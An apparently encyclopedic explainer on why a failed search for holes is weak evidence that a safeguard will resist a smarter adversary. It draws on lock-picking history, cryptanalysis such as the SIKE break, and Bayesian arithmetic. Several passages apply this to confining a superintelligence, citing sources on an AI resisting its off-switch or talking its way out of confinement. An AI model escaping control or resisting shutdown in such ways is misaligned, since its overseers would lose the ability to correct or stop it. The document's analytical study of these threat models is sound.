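# The argument that a much smarter adversary can succeed where careful analysis finds no hole

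## What does the argument claim?

The argument is that when people examine a safeguard and find no way past it, they have little reason to conclude that it is safe against an opponent far more capable than they are, because such an opponent may find a way that they could not imagine.

Makers of locks and ciphers faced versions of this problem long before computers existed. In recent decades the argument has become central to a debate about whether people could keep control of an artificial intelligence (AI) that thinks better than they do, for instance by running it on an isolated computer that they can switch off. The adversary considered in that debate is usually a superintelligence, a hypothetical system much more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Advanced agent properties*, a page on the AI safety reference website Arbital, defines the term more strictly, as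 a system that outperforms every human on every cognitive problem.

The analyst is the person who carefully examines a safeguard or plan and finds no flaw in it. The adversary is an agent trying to defeat the safeguard, and here it is usually more capable than the analyst. Kent, in a document on the security of internet routing, notes that the people responsible for a system decide whom to count as an adversary, and often describe classes of adversary with similar abilities or motives instead of naming individuals. A hole is any way of defeating the safeguard, whether or not anyone has noticed it, such as a weak hinge or a guard who takes bribes.

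Every safety analysis also rests on a threat model, a set of assumptions about what an adversary can know, reach and do. Rescorla and Korver (2003) write in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a guide for people who write internet standards, that a threat model identifies the threats that concern the designers and explicitly puts other threats out of scope. Designers of internet protocols, for example, generally assume that an attacker controls almost the whole line between two computers but has not broken into either one. Rescorla and Korver concede that a sufficiently determined and well-resourced attacker can defeat nearly every security system. An analyst's finding of no hole therefore holds only under the analyst's assumptions, and an adversary may win by doing something those assumptions left out.

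### The six steps

The argument runs as follows:

1. The analyst examined the safeguard and found no hole.
2. A hole may exist all the same.
3. A more capable adversary is likelier than the analyst to find it.
4. The adversary wants to use it.
5. The adversary has the time, access and resources to use it.
6. So the analyst's failure to find a hole is weak ground for calling the safeguard safe.

A householder has a good lock on the front door. It contains six tumblers, small metal parts that block the bolt until the key lifts each of them to exactly the right height. The owner spends an evening trying old keys and a bent hairpin, fails, and decides that nobody could open the door without the key (step 1). But no workshop makes perfect parts, so the tumblers fit imperfectly, and when someone pushes on the bolt, some take more of the strain than others (step 2).

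Now a locksmith inspects the same lock. The locksmith pushes on the bolt, feels for a tumbler that binds, lifts it until it goes loose, and moves on to the next one that binds. When the last tumbler comes free, the bolt slides back. *Lock*, an 1860 article in Encyclopaedia Britannica, describes this procedure in detail. The procedure is effective because it breaks one large problem into small ones. If each of the six tumblers has ten possible heights, there are a million possible keys, and the owner was right that nobody would guess the correct one. But someone who can settle the tumblers one at a time needs at most sixty trials. The locksmith is therefore much more likely to find the hole than the owner was (step 3).

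Suppose this locksmith is in debt and knows that the owner keeps cash in the house (step 4). Suppose also that the family is about to leave for a fortnight (step 5). The owner's failure to get in with a hairpin is then a poor reason to trust the door (step 6). A person can fail to see a way in even though one exists, which is also the idea behind Schneier's law, the saying that anyone can design a security system that they themselves cannot break.

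Something close to this happened to Joseph Bramah, an English inventor who patented a famous lock in the 1780s. Bramah declared that nobody could make an instrument to open it. According to the Encyclopaedia Britannica article, he had called "impossible" what "he only did not see how to do himself". Pickers beat his early design, and in 1817 one of his workmen added false notches to mislead them. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs opened the improved lock, which had hung for years in the Bramah firm's window as a public challenge. This took him nineteen hours according to Britannica, or about 51 hours spread over sixteen days according to other accounts. The firm then refitted the lock and put the challenge back. Price reported in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* that the makers now felt sure it would defeat people as skilful as Hobbs. Their claim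 was more modest than Bramah's because it specified the class of adversary that the lock should resist.

### Where the argument can fail

The case against the owner's door depends on steps 2 to 5 together, and it collapses if any one of them is false.

If a safeguard has no hole, a more skilled adversary has nothing to find. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is the standard example. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because people can play this game perfectly too. The page also warns that this result covers only moves on the board, and an opponent who could pay a bystander to punch the other player would have options outside the game. Anyone who claims that a safeguard has no hole therefore has to say what counts as part of the safeguard. The same is true of locks. The rules of a picking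 challenge forbid force, but a burglar could cut off the projecting nose of a Bramah lock and pull out the working parts.

There may also be a hole that the adversary is no more likely to find than the owner is. The locksmith's method works because a binding tumbler feels different from a free one. E. B. Denison, an English designer, proposed a small catch that jams a Bramah lock as soon as anyone tries to feel the pressure on its parts. Britannica's writer judged that Hobbs's method would have failed against a challenge lock with that catch. Without clues, the expert has to guess among all the possible keys, much as the owner would. Arbital describes the general form of this exception as a problem whose one good solution is a peak in a perfectly flat plain. Nothing there shows the searcher which direction is better, so a more advanced agent might do no better than a human.

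The claim that the adversary has a motive is separate from the claim that it is able to win. Most locksmiths could open their neighbours' doors but don't want to. Similarly, a critic can accept that a machine would be brilliant and still deny that it would have goals that set it against its makers, so the claim about motive needs its own defence for AI systems. Arbital's page names two abilities that would together lead a machine to resist someone pressing its off-switch. One is enough awareness of its situation to know that it has a switch and that its goals would suffer if someone used it. The other is the ability to plan backwards from goals to actions across many fields.

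Finally, the adversary may know about the hole and want to use it but lack the means. A lock that takes nineteen hours to pick protects a house well if the house is empty for only one hour. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the handbook for an international standard on the security of computer products, lets an evaluator set aside a possible weakness if conditions at the place of use prevent anyone from exploiting it, for instance because only authorised users can physically reach the product. Such assumptions need checking, though. Britannica's writer pointed out that a picker can do part of the work one day, record the measurements, and return on another. He added that a business should most fear its own clerks and servants, who have the most time alone with the lock.

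The door may be safe in each of these cases, but the evidence for that is the locksmith's honesty, the catch inside the lock, or the fact that somebody is always at home. An owner who wants to reject the conclusion needs evidence of that kind rather than the results of a search.

### Might win, will probably win, will almost certainly win

Step 6 is a statement about evidence and does not imply that the safeguard will fail. People on both sides of the AI debate often confuse the forecasts that the adversary might win, will probably win, and will almost certainly win.

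A little arithmetic shows how far apart they are. Let *h* be the probability that a hole exists, *f* the probability that the adversary finds it if it exists, *w* the probability that an adversary who has found it wants to use it, and *m* the probability that such an adversary then has the means. The probability that the adversary wins is

P(win) = *h* × *f* × *w* × *m*.

If all four numbers are 0.8, the adversary wins about 41% of the time, even though each step is likely on its own. If the numbers are equal, each would have to exceed about 0.84 for the adversary to win more often than not, and be nearly 0.99 for a 95% chance of winning.

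The claim "the adversary might win" requires only that none of the four numbers is zero or negligible. This version is easy to defend but gives little guidance on how worried to be, since a one-in-a-thousand chance satisfies it. Much writing about superintelligence uses this form. A passage on Arbital, for example, compares a sufficiently powerful AI that "might" talk its way out of confinement to a superhuman Go player who might beat the best human even after giving away a two-stone head start. Readers can easily take such a sentence for a prediction.

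The claim that the adversary will probably win needs a further premise, that safeguards of this kind usually have holes and that adversaries of this kind usually find and use them before the defenders can close them. Sometimes there is good evidence for this premise. After Hobbs's demonstrations in 1851, people had reason to think that he could open almost any English tumbler lock then on sale, including ones he had never touched, because all of them shared the weakness that his method exploited. People can even expect the adversary to win without knowing the method, which writers on AI call Vingean uncertainty.

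The claim that the adversary will almost certainly win requires several premises that someone can reject while accepting that a superintelligence might get past a given safeguard. Some hole must nearly always exist, the adversary must nearly always find one, and the defenders must have almost no chance of noticing a failed attempt and responding to it. The adversary must also be almost certain to have the motive and the means. Defenders of this version usually appeal to what they call rich domains, which have so many possible actions, or so many unknown rules, that nobody can search them completely. They argue that closing one route in such a domain leaves many others open. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a conclusion of about this strength in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

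### What kind of advantage?

A "more capable" adversary may be cleverer than the analyst, or have more time, more knowledge, more copies of itself at work, or more attempts. Proponents of the argument often fail to distinguish these advantages, although they help in different ways and a defender would counter them differently.

Professional evaluators score many of them separately. IPA, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, explains the Common Criteria method, in which an evaluator scores an attack on the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity for access and equipment it needs. The total measures how strong an attacker would have to be. In one of IPA's examples, an expert using a modified version of a tool from the internet succeeds within two weeks. That attack scores 2 points for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for equipment, for a total of 12. A product at the lower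 assurance levels has to resist only attacks worth up to 9 points, so it could pass with this known hole in it. It would fail at the next level up, where it would have to resist attacks worth up to 13 points. When evaluators find a hole that only a stronger attacker could exploit, they record it as a "residual vulnerability" under the rules of the Common Criteria handbook.

The weights differ between schemes. On the general scale described by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, time can add up to 19 points, knowledge of the product up to 11 and expertise up to 8. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has much more even weights. For devising an attack, more than a month of effort and a team of experts from different fields each score 5 points. These numbers are working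 conventions and do not measure how much a unit of intelligence is worth, but they show that specialists treat expertise as one of several factors.

The history of lock-picking shows how easily people mistake knowledge for cleverness. Britannica had printed the method of feeling for binding tumblers nearly thirty years before its 1860 article, and any thief who read it could have used it. Hobbs failed in a challenge against a lock by the Birmingham maker Cotterill because he expected an older model and did not know it had a second ring inside. When he saw the second ring, he admitted that he did not yet know how to pick the lock and declined to try.

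An adversary can surprise the analyst without being cleverer overall. Arbital's page on uncontainability allows for a program that is less competent than a human in general but searches a part of the problem that people find hard to handle. Conversely, an agent can be far ahead in one area and harmless in another. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of a strong chess program. A novice cannot foresee its moves but knows that it will not reach out and knock over the board.

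A thousand copies of one locksmith can work on a thousand doors at once, but they all know the same tricks and will tend to miss the same things. Repeated attempts help when each has some independent chance of success. At 1% per attempt, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and three hundred give 95%. But if the safeguard has no hole, the chance is zero however often the adversary tries, and if the defender changes the lock after the first failure, later attempts may have a different chance of success.

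An attack may also need a clever adversary only once, to devise it. ENISA has evaluators rate the work of devising an attack separately from the work of repeating it on another device, and they assume that a different attacker repeats it using step-by-step instructions. One capable adversary who finds a hole and writes the instructions can therefore enable people no cleverer than the analyst to exploit it.

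## How much does it prove that a careful person found no hole?

Cryptographers have long had to answer this question because they design ciphers and break other people's. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers, wrote in 1864 that everyone with even a moderate knowledge of deciphering is convinced he can construct a cipher nobody else can solve. The historian David Kahn observed in *The Codebreakers* that few false beliefs have gripped so many intelligent people so firmly as this one. In his monthly newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) wrote the version people now quote. He told amateur designers that creating an algorithm they can't break themselves isn't even hard, and that the hard part is creating one nobody else can break after years of analysis. In 2004 the writer Cory Doctorow named the saying Schneier's law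 and extended it from ciphers to all security systems.

Schneier grants that amateurs occasionally design strong ciphers. In a later blog post, *Schneier's Law*, he says the mistake is to offer one's own failure to break a cipher as evidence that it is unbreakable. A reader's comment under that post quotes Phil Zimmermann, creator of the email encryption program PGP, who made this mistake as a student in the early 1970s. He believed that even the most resourceful intelligence agency could not break his encryption scheme. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in elementary codebreaking. An unskilled designer will fail to break a cipher whether it is strong or weak, so the failure is almost no evidence either way.

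### Why ordinary testing does not help

Engineers usually check a product by using it, which can show that its features work but not that it is secure. If a word processor prints a page, the print function works. Schneier (1997) points out in *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks* that a safe that opens for the right combination may still open for a safecracker, and that no test can prove the absence of flaws. Even a thousand people could use an encryption program for a month and report every crash and confusing menu without learning whether a spy could read their files.

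Ordinary users run into faults by accident, while an adversary looks for them. *Security in the Real World* (Schneier, 1999) contrasts safety engineering, which has to cope with random faults, with security engineering, which has to cope with someone who repeatedly makes exactly the wrong thing fail at exactly the wrong time. If a program misbehaves on one input in a billion, most users will never notice, but an attacker who knows the input can type it every time.

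The attacker also needs only one hole, so the defender must close them all. If a system has a hundred places where a hole could be, and its designers have a 99% chance of securing each one, the chance that they secured all hundred is only about 37%. That calculation covers only the places they thought of. Schneier mentions art thieves in California who got into houses by cutting through the walls with a chainsaw, so the quality of the locks didn't matter.

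This imbalance is smaller when somebody is watching. A slot machine on a casino floor stands among guards and cameras, so a thief with a drill must evade them all, and a single mistake ends the attempt. Schneier contrasts this with a casino that lets customers take the machine home for a month and promises to pay whatever it shows on its return. The rule that an attacker needs only one hole applies best to the second casino, where customers can experiment privately and as often as they like, as an attacker can with a copy of a published cipher.

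Expert review is better than ordinary testing because reviewers look for faults on purpose, but it too has limits. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier (1999) describes a client who had no training in cryptography and wanted his own encryption algorithm. Schneier's company broke it in a day. The client repaired it, the company broke it again in two days, and he repaired it again. The fourth version survived the full 40 hours that the contract paid for, and the client was happy. But the repairs had removed only the flaws that the reviewers could see, so any others remained. Schneier thought the client was in one way worse off than before, because the original flaws had been obvious to any competent cryptographer, whereas the final version could pass a few days' inspection and still be weak.

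### What a clean review is worth

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much the client should have learned. Let *p* be the probability, before the review, that the safeguard has a hole. Let *d* be the probability that the reviewer would find a hole if there is one. A clean review can come about in two ways: the safeguard has a hole and the reviewer missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or it has none, which has probability 1 − *p*. (This assumes that reviewers never report holes that don't exist.) The chance that a hole remains after a clean review is therefore

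P(hole remains) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

If *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.8, then 500 of every thousand safeguards have a hole. The reviewer finds it in 400 of them and misses it in 100. The 500 sound safeguards also pass, so 100 of the 600 that pass have a hole. A pass therefore lowers the chance of a hole from 50% to about 17%. A pass from an amateur who finds only one hole in twenty would lower it to just under 49%, which illustrates Schneier's law.

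It also matters how likely a safeguard was to be sound before the review. Schneier thought any given amateur cipher was unlikely to be secure. If 950 of the thousand safeguards have a hole, the same good reviewer misses 190 of them and passes the 50 sound ones, so a safeguard that passes still has a 79% chance of having a hole.

With even odds again, suppose a second reviewer, just as good as the first, works independently and finds 80 of the 100 holes that the first missed. That leaves 20 bad safeguards among the 520 that pass both reviews, or about 4%. But if both reviewers went to the same school, read the same papers and use the same tools, the second might find only 10 of the 100 missed holes, because the other 90 are of a kind that neither would think of. That leaves 90 bad safeguards among 590, or about 15%, and the second review has given the client almost no new information.

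Adding more reviewers does not help find a hole that depends on a technique nobody in the profession knows. If one hole in ten is of this kind, 50 of the original 500 bad safeguards will pass however many people review them. The chance that a safeguard that passes has a hole then cannot fall below 50 in 550, or about 9%.

The risk of a break-in is the chance that a hole remains, given by these figures, multiplied by the adversary's chance of finding it. A single good review leaves a 17% chance of a hole, so an adversary with a 90% chance of finding it has a 15% chance of success, provided that the adversary also has the motive and the means. An adversary who thinks exactly as the reviewer does might have a 5% chance of finding it, which puts the risk below 1%. A clean review is thus much better evidence of safety against people who resemble the reviewer than against anyone with different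 knowledge or greater ability.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Some safety analyses go further than reporting that nobody found a hole. They calculate that the risk is extremely small, say one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that readers should not accept such a number as it stands, because it is the probability of disaster on the condition that the analysis is sound. Let *X* mean that the disaster happens and *A* that the analysis is sound. The probability that a reader actually needs is

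P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, and its argument looks so solid that the chance of a serious flaw is only one in a thousand. Suppose also that if there were a flaw, the chance of disaster would still be only one in a thousand. The part of the formula that covers a flawed analysis is then a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is flawed.

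If anything, one in a thousand is too low an estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all journals received the scrutiny that the leading ones get. An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its arithmetic. The physicist Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because a piece of control software used imperial units.

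Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at Geneva, as their main test case, but the clearest flaw they describe was in the safety analysis for an older collider, the RHIC in New York. Physicists had estimated that the chance of the RHIC creating a form of matter that would consume the planet was below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being unsound, far larger than the risk it was meant to bound. The RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the reasoning. The original analysts had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, even if most planets are destroyed.

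The chance that the analysis is wrong matters more as the claimed risk gets smaller. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point about the Large Hadron Collider. It recounts a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster involving black holes. Even a one-in-a-million chance that this reasoning was flawed, combined with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it was, would give a probability of 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times as large.

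Doubt about an analysis should not raise a middling probability, since errors can run in either direction, but it should raise an estimate of one in a billion, which has very little room to go down. Ord and colleagues argue that the formula would not forbid every act that can't be proved safe beyond all doubt. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they see no plausible mechanism connecting pencils with catastrophe, so dropping one is no more suspect than holding on to it. They accept that their own paper may contain a mistake, but a reader who thinks their method is 90% likely to be wrong should still revise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

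The weakest point in such calculations is P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of disaster if the analysis is unsound. An unsound analysis can still reach a true conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the collider analysis, they obtained an upper limit of one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. Ord and colleagues concede that P(*X* | not *A*) is the hardest term to estimate, and recommend adding independent arguments so that the failure of one matters less. A later safety study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider did this. The study argued that such black holes would decay, that if they didn't decay they would keep an electric charge that makes them easy to stop, and that if both claims were wrong, dense stars would already have shown the damage.

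An adversary makes this term larger. A collider might run for years on a flawed safety analysis without harm, because nothing in the collider is searching for the flaw. But someone attacking a bank will look for the assumption that the bank's analysts got wrong. If the adversary has an even chance of finding and using the flaw, the one-in-a-billion report in the example above corresponds to a risk of about one in two thousand.

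### The break of SIKE

In 2011 David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed SIDH, a way for two people to agree on a secret key while others listen to everything they send. They meant it to resist quantum computers, which could one day defeat much of today's encryption. A team from universities and companies including Amazon and Microsoft developed it into a full system called SIKE and entered it in a public contest that the US standards agency NIST had launched in 2017. According to Communications of the ACM, NIST admitted 69 candidates to the opening round. By July 2022 it had chosen four for standardisation and kept SIKE and three others for further study. Microsoft was offering $50,000 to anyone who could break a reduced version of SIKE.

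Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* describes SIDH as a pair of secret walks through a vast network. Each point in the network is an elliptic curve, a type of equation useful for encryption, and each line is a way of transforming one curve into another. Alice and Bob start at the same point, walk at random and announce their endpoints but not their routes. Each then repeats their own kind of walk from the other's endpoint, and they arrive at a common secret. An eavesdropper who knows only the endpoints can't work out the routes. But to make the method work, Alice and Bob must also announce where their secret transformations send certain fixed points. In *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, a talk to mathematicians two days after the news of the break, Sutherland (2022) said this extra information had "always been a concern for SIDH".

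Thomas Decru, a researcher in Leuven, was trying to extend SIDH for use elsewhere in cryptography. He failed, but the attempt gave him an idea for an attack. While reading more about the subject, he and his colleague Wouter Castryck came across a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, fourteen years before SIDH existed. The theorem concerns abelian surfaces, which are more complicated than elliptic curves and can sometimes be made by gluing two of them together. Castryck told Quanta Magazine that once they saw how the theorem applied, the attack took them one or two days.

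Like the locksmith, the attacker works out one small part of the key at a time. The attacker guesses the first digits of Bob's secret, uses the guess to glue Bob's public curve to another curve, and then follows a long chain of transformations from one surface to the next. If the guess is right, the surface at the end splits back into two curves, by Kani's theorem. A wrong guess is so unlikely to produce a split that the attacker can ignore the possibility. In the smallest of the four versions proposed to NIST, the secret is one of 3¹³⁷ numbers, or roughly 10⁶⁵, which is far too many to try. But by guessing two base-3 digits at a time, the attacker needs only about 300 tests on average.

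Castryck and Decru (2022) reported in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* that their program broke this version in about 62 minutes on a single processor core, and the largest version in 20 hours and 37 minutes. On 22 July 2022 they told the SIKE team about the attack, and on 30 July they put the paper online. Soon afterwards another expert cut the time for the smallest version to ten minutes, and Sutherland announced that he could solve the $50,000 challenge in under five minutes. A notice on Microsoft's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Team SIDH / SIKE* page now warns people not to use either system.

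Hasnain, in *“Quantum-Safe” Crypto Hacked by 10-Year-Old PC*, reports that the cryptographer Jonathan Katz suspected fewer than 50 people in the world had the knowledge needed to find the attack. If he was right, most of the reviewers lacked the same knowledge, and another hundred like them would have added little. Even the right knowledge was not always enough. Kristin Lauter had helped to develop this branch of cryptography and had also worked on abelian surfaces, but she told Quanta Magazine "shame on me" for not thinking of using them in an attack.

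The case supports the argument that a safeguard can still have a hole after years of expert attention, but finding this one did not take superhuman ability. Castryck and Decru knew something from another part of mathematics and had a reason to approach the problem in an unusual way. Just before they posted their paper, they learned that Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale were pursuing related ideas. There had also been a partial warning in an earlier attack that worked only on lopsided versions of the system, which Castryck and Decru (2023) list in their slides for *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*.

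One could also read the episode as a success for public review. The attackers were academics, and they published their result before the system became a standard. NIST had not yet trusted SIKE enough to choose it, and Jao took some comfort in the timing. But in the previous round, the cryptographer Ward Beullens had broken another candidate, Rainbow, with an attack that took a weekend to run. He too had found a new approach to the underlying mathematics.

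### Ciphers that survived

SIKE's sudden collapse was unusual. Christopher Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, said in an article republished on StatNano (2022) that serious attacks on a new system usually come soon after people propose it or start to pay attention to it, and that otherwise they tend to build up gradually. Attackers had made essentially no progress against SIDH for more than a decade before they broke it completely. If Peikert is right about the usual pattern, a system that has drawn heavy attention for many years is a safer choice than a new one, because most of the weak ones have already failed.

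The contest for the Advanced Encryption Standard in the late 1990s followed that pattern. Designers submitted fifteen ciphers, and by June 1999 cryptographers had broken four of them, one during the question session after its presentation. Schneier's own team entered Twofish and spent over 1,000 hours attacking it, partly by breaking simplified versions. Work of this kind gives more information than a bare report that nobody succeeded, because it shows how much of the design the attackers had left to break.

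By then some older systems had been studied for much longer. Analysts had spent hundreds of thousands of hours on DES, an American standard cipher, and its strengthened form, triple-DES. RSA, which uses one key to encrypt and another to decrypt, had withstood twenty years of analysis. Schneier advised companies to use systems like these instead of inventing their own, since no company could pay for that much scrutiny. In the April 1999 *Crypto-Gram*, he compared this to choosing an antibiotic with decades of research behind it over an untried powder.

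Many failed attacks on a cipher can be strong evidence that it has no hole, even if each attacker was unlikely to find one. Suppose a thousand able people attack a cipher independently, and each has a 1% chance of finding a hole if there is one. The chance that all of them miss it is about one in 23,000. Real attackers are not independent, but they come from different countries and generations, and they have good reason to publish a successful attack because it builds a cryptographer's reputation. Over the decades, new people also bring new mathematics, which reduces the blind spots that a single group would share.

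But whether a system survives has always depended on the attacker's means. Schneier wrote in 1998 that the 56-bit key of DES was already too short for most purposes, because a fast enough computer can try every key. A large quantum computer would threaten RSA. Attackers have also often bypassed sound mathematics, for instance by exploiting a badly made random-number generator. Dustin Moody, a mathematician at NIST, told Communications of the ACM that cryptographers can say at most that many smart people have looked at a system for years and see no promising way to attack it.

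The share of holes that no human reviewer would ever find determines how far that reassurance extends to an adversary much smarter than all of those people. Suppose human attackers have found every hole that humans can find in the thousand safeguards, half of which have a hole. The chance that a safeguard in which they found nothing is still open to an adversary who misses nothing is about 9% if one hole in ten is beyond humans, and 33% if half are. The history of cryptography doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth, because it includes only the holes that people eventually found.

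## How can anyone expect a smarter opponent to win without knowing how?

An analyst who finds no hole must still estimate the adversary's chance of finding one in order to estimate the risk. This is hard when the adversary is much smarter, because the analyst can't predict a search that depends on ideas beyond their own. Some writers on AI reply that Vingean uncertainty is often enough, because a person can be unsure what a smarter agent will do and still be fairly sure that it will get the result it seeks.

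The name comes from Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer. In a passage reprinted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, Vinge recalls trying to write something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can tell readers that a character is a genius, but to show the genius's best ideas, the author has to think of them first. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) argued that other writers had the same trouble. Those who tried to extrapolate technology carefully "felt an opaque wall across the future", because their stories soon reached minds greater than their own. Vinge believed that at that point "our models must be discarded".

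Arbital's contributors agree that people cannot foresee a superior mind's exact actions, but they think people can still know something about it. *Vinge's Principle*, on Arbital, states that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. If you could always tell where a stronger chess player would move next, you could make those moves yourself and play at least as well.

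In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turns this reasoning into a proof by contradiction. He supposes that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

The proof doesn't rule out predicting some of the decisions. For example, anyone can predict a grandmaster's move when only one is legal. The proof also assumes that whoever can predict a decision must be as intelligent as the agent that makes it. A reader commenting on the Arbital page objects that a person could work through a chess program's calculations on paper to get its exact moves. That is true in principle, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person checking one position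 a second without stopping would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its work. Vinge's principle is best understood as a claim about what people can predict without a machine's help and in time to use the answer.

### Predicting the result instead of the moves

Yudkowsky explains how a forecast can be justified despite this limit in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. As a weak chess player, he would try to predict the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, by looking for the best move he could find. In the same position, he would predict the same move for a lesser grandmaster, whom he calls Mr. G. His belief that Kasparov is the better player must therefore be about how a game between them would end. He expects it to end in one of the vast number of positions that count as wins for Kasparov, but he doesn't know which one.

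In another example, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't say whether the friend will turn left or right at each junction, yet he is confident that they will arrive. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in a different part of town and took a completely different route. Astronomers predict where a planet will be by calculating its path from its current position, but he predicts the arrival without working out the route. He needs to know that his friend wants to reach the airport, can plan a route and knows the city well enough to drive it.

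Expecting an agent to succeed without knowing how need not be alarming, and a passenger is glad to expect it of a driver. From his proof, Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make a completely safe AI impossible. But people often have good reason to trust an agent whose steps they can't foresee, so his conclusion needs further premises about how well people can know the agent's goals.

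### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Deep Blue lost a match to Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997, according to Arbital's *Deep Blue* and a reader's comment on that page. Arbital's contributors use Deep Blue in a thought experiment to distinguish the uncertainty of facing a strong player from mere ignorance.

Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you write down a probability for every legal move. Your probabilities can be well calibrated even if you know very little. If it has 20 legal moves and you give each of them 5%, exactly one of the 20 forecasts will come true, which is 5% of them. A second opponent, RandomBlue, picks each move at random, using the probabilities you would have written down for Deep Blue in the same position. You would assign the same probabilities to either opponent's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat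 RandomBlue.

A simplified game shows how this is possible. Suppose that a position offers three moves, A, B and C, and that exactly one of them is good. The rules of the game determine which one it is, but you can't work it out. You think there is a 50% chance that it is A, a 30% chance that it is B and a 20% chance that it is C. You also trust Deep Blue to find the good move, so those are your probabilities for what it will play. RandomBlue plays A, B and C with the same frequencies, but its choice has no connection with which move is good. It succeeds only when the lottery happens to match the truth, and the chance of that is

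0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38.

If a game contains ten such positions, you expect Deep Blue to play the good move in all ten. RandomBlue has about a one in 16,000 chance of doing so. You would have about a one in 1,000 chance if you always chose the move that looked best to you. RandomBlue's lottery uses only your own knowledge of chess, and it does worse than you because it often picks moves you rated lower.

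A surprising move is therefore good news from RandomBlue and bad news from Deep Blue. If RandomBlue plays C, you still think there is only a 20% chance that C is good, so you are pleased. If Deep Blue plays C, you conclude that C was good and you misjudged it. In real chess, some good moves are much stronger than others, and a move that looked unlikely to you usually has to be far stronger than you thought for Deep Blue to rank it above all the alternatives. So the more Deep Blue's move surprises you, the worse you expect the rest of the game to go.

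It is odd to hold both forecasts, because a chess game consists entirely of its moves. If every move has the same probability against either opponent, then every complete game should have the same probability too, and so should every result. Someone who could trace all the consequences of the rules would have to accept this. But that person would also know the best move in each position and would give it a probability of 100% (leaving ties aside), so RandomBlue would always play it and would be as strong as Deep Blue. Real people lack what Arbital calls logical omniscience, which means knowing everything that follows from what one already knows. Because nobody can work out the probabilities of all possible games, we have to judge the result separately, from what we know about the kind of player making the moves.

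If that judgement is wrong, the spectator will also misread the moves. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky wrote a commentary after the second game and posted it while AlphaGo was winning the third. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game after playing several moves that really were bad. In a note to *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), he acknowledged that the loss had at least partly invalidated his commentary. A spectator who assumed that every strange move concealed a deep plan would have become more confident in AlphaGo as its position got worse.

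### How sure can one be in chess?

Chess players can put a number on the forecast. The Elo rating system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating that rises after good results and falls after bad ones. If the weaker player has rating *W* and the stronger has rating *S*, the weaker player's expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*S* − *W*) / 400)).

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. Players with equal ratings each expect half a point per game. A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent expects 0.76 points per game. Each additional 400 rating points of lead multiplies the ratio between the two expected scores by ten.

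The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, estimated his own rating at about 1100 and gave the rating of the chess program Stockfish 14 as 3549. Dividing the 2,449-point difference by 400 gives 6.1225, and 10 to that power is about 1.3 million, so his expected score is roughly one point in 1.3 million games. His chance of winning a given game can't be higher than that, because the expected score also includes draws. Stockfish has improved since. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, puts its rating at around 3653, which would make the figure about one in 2.4 million.

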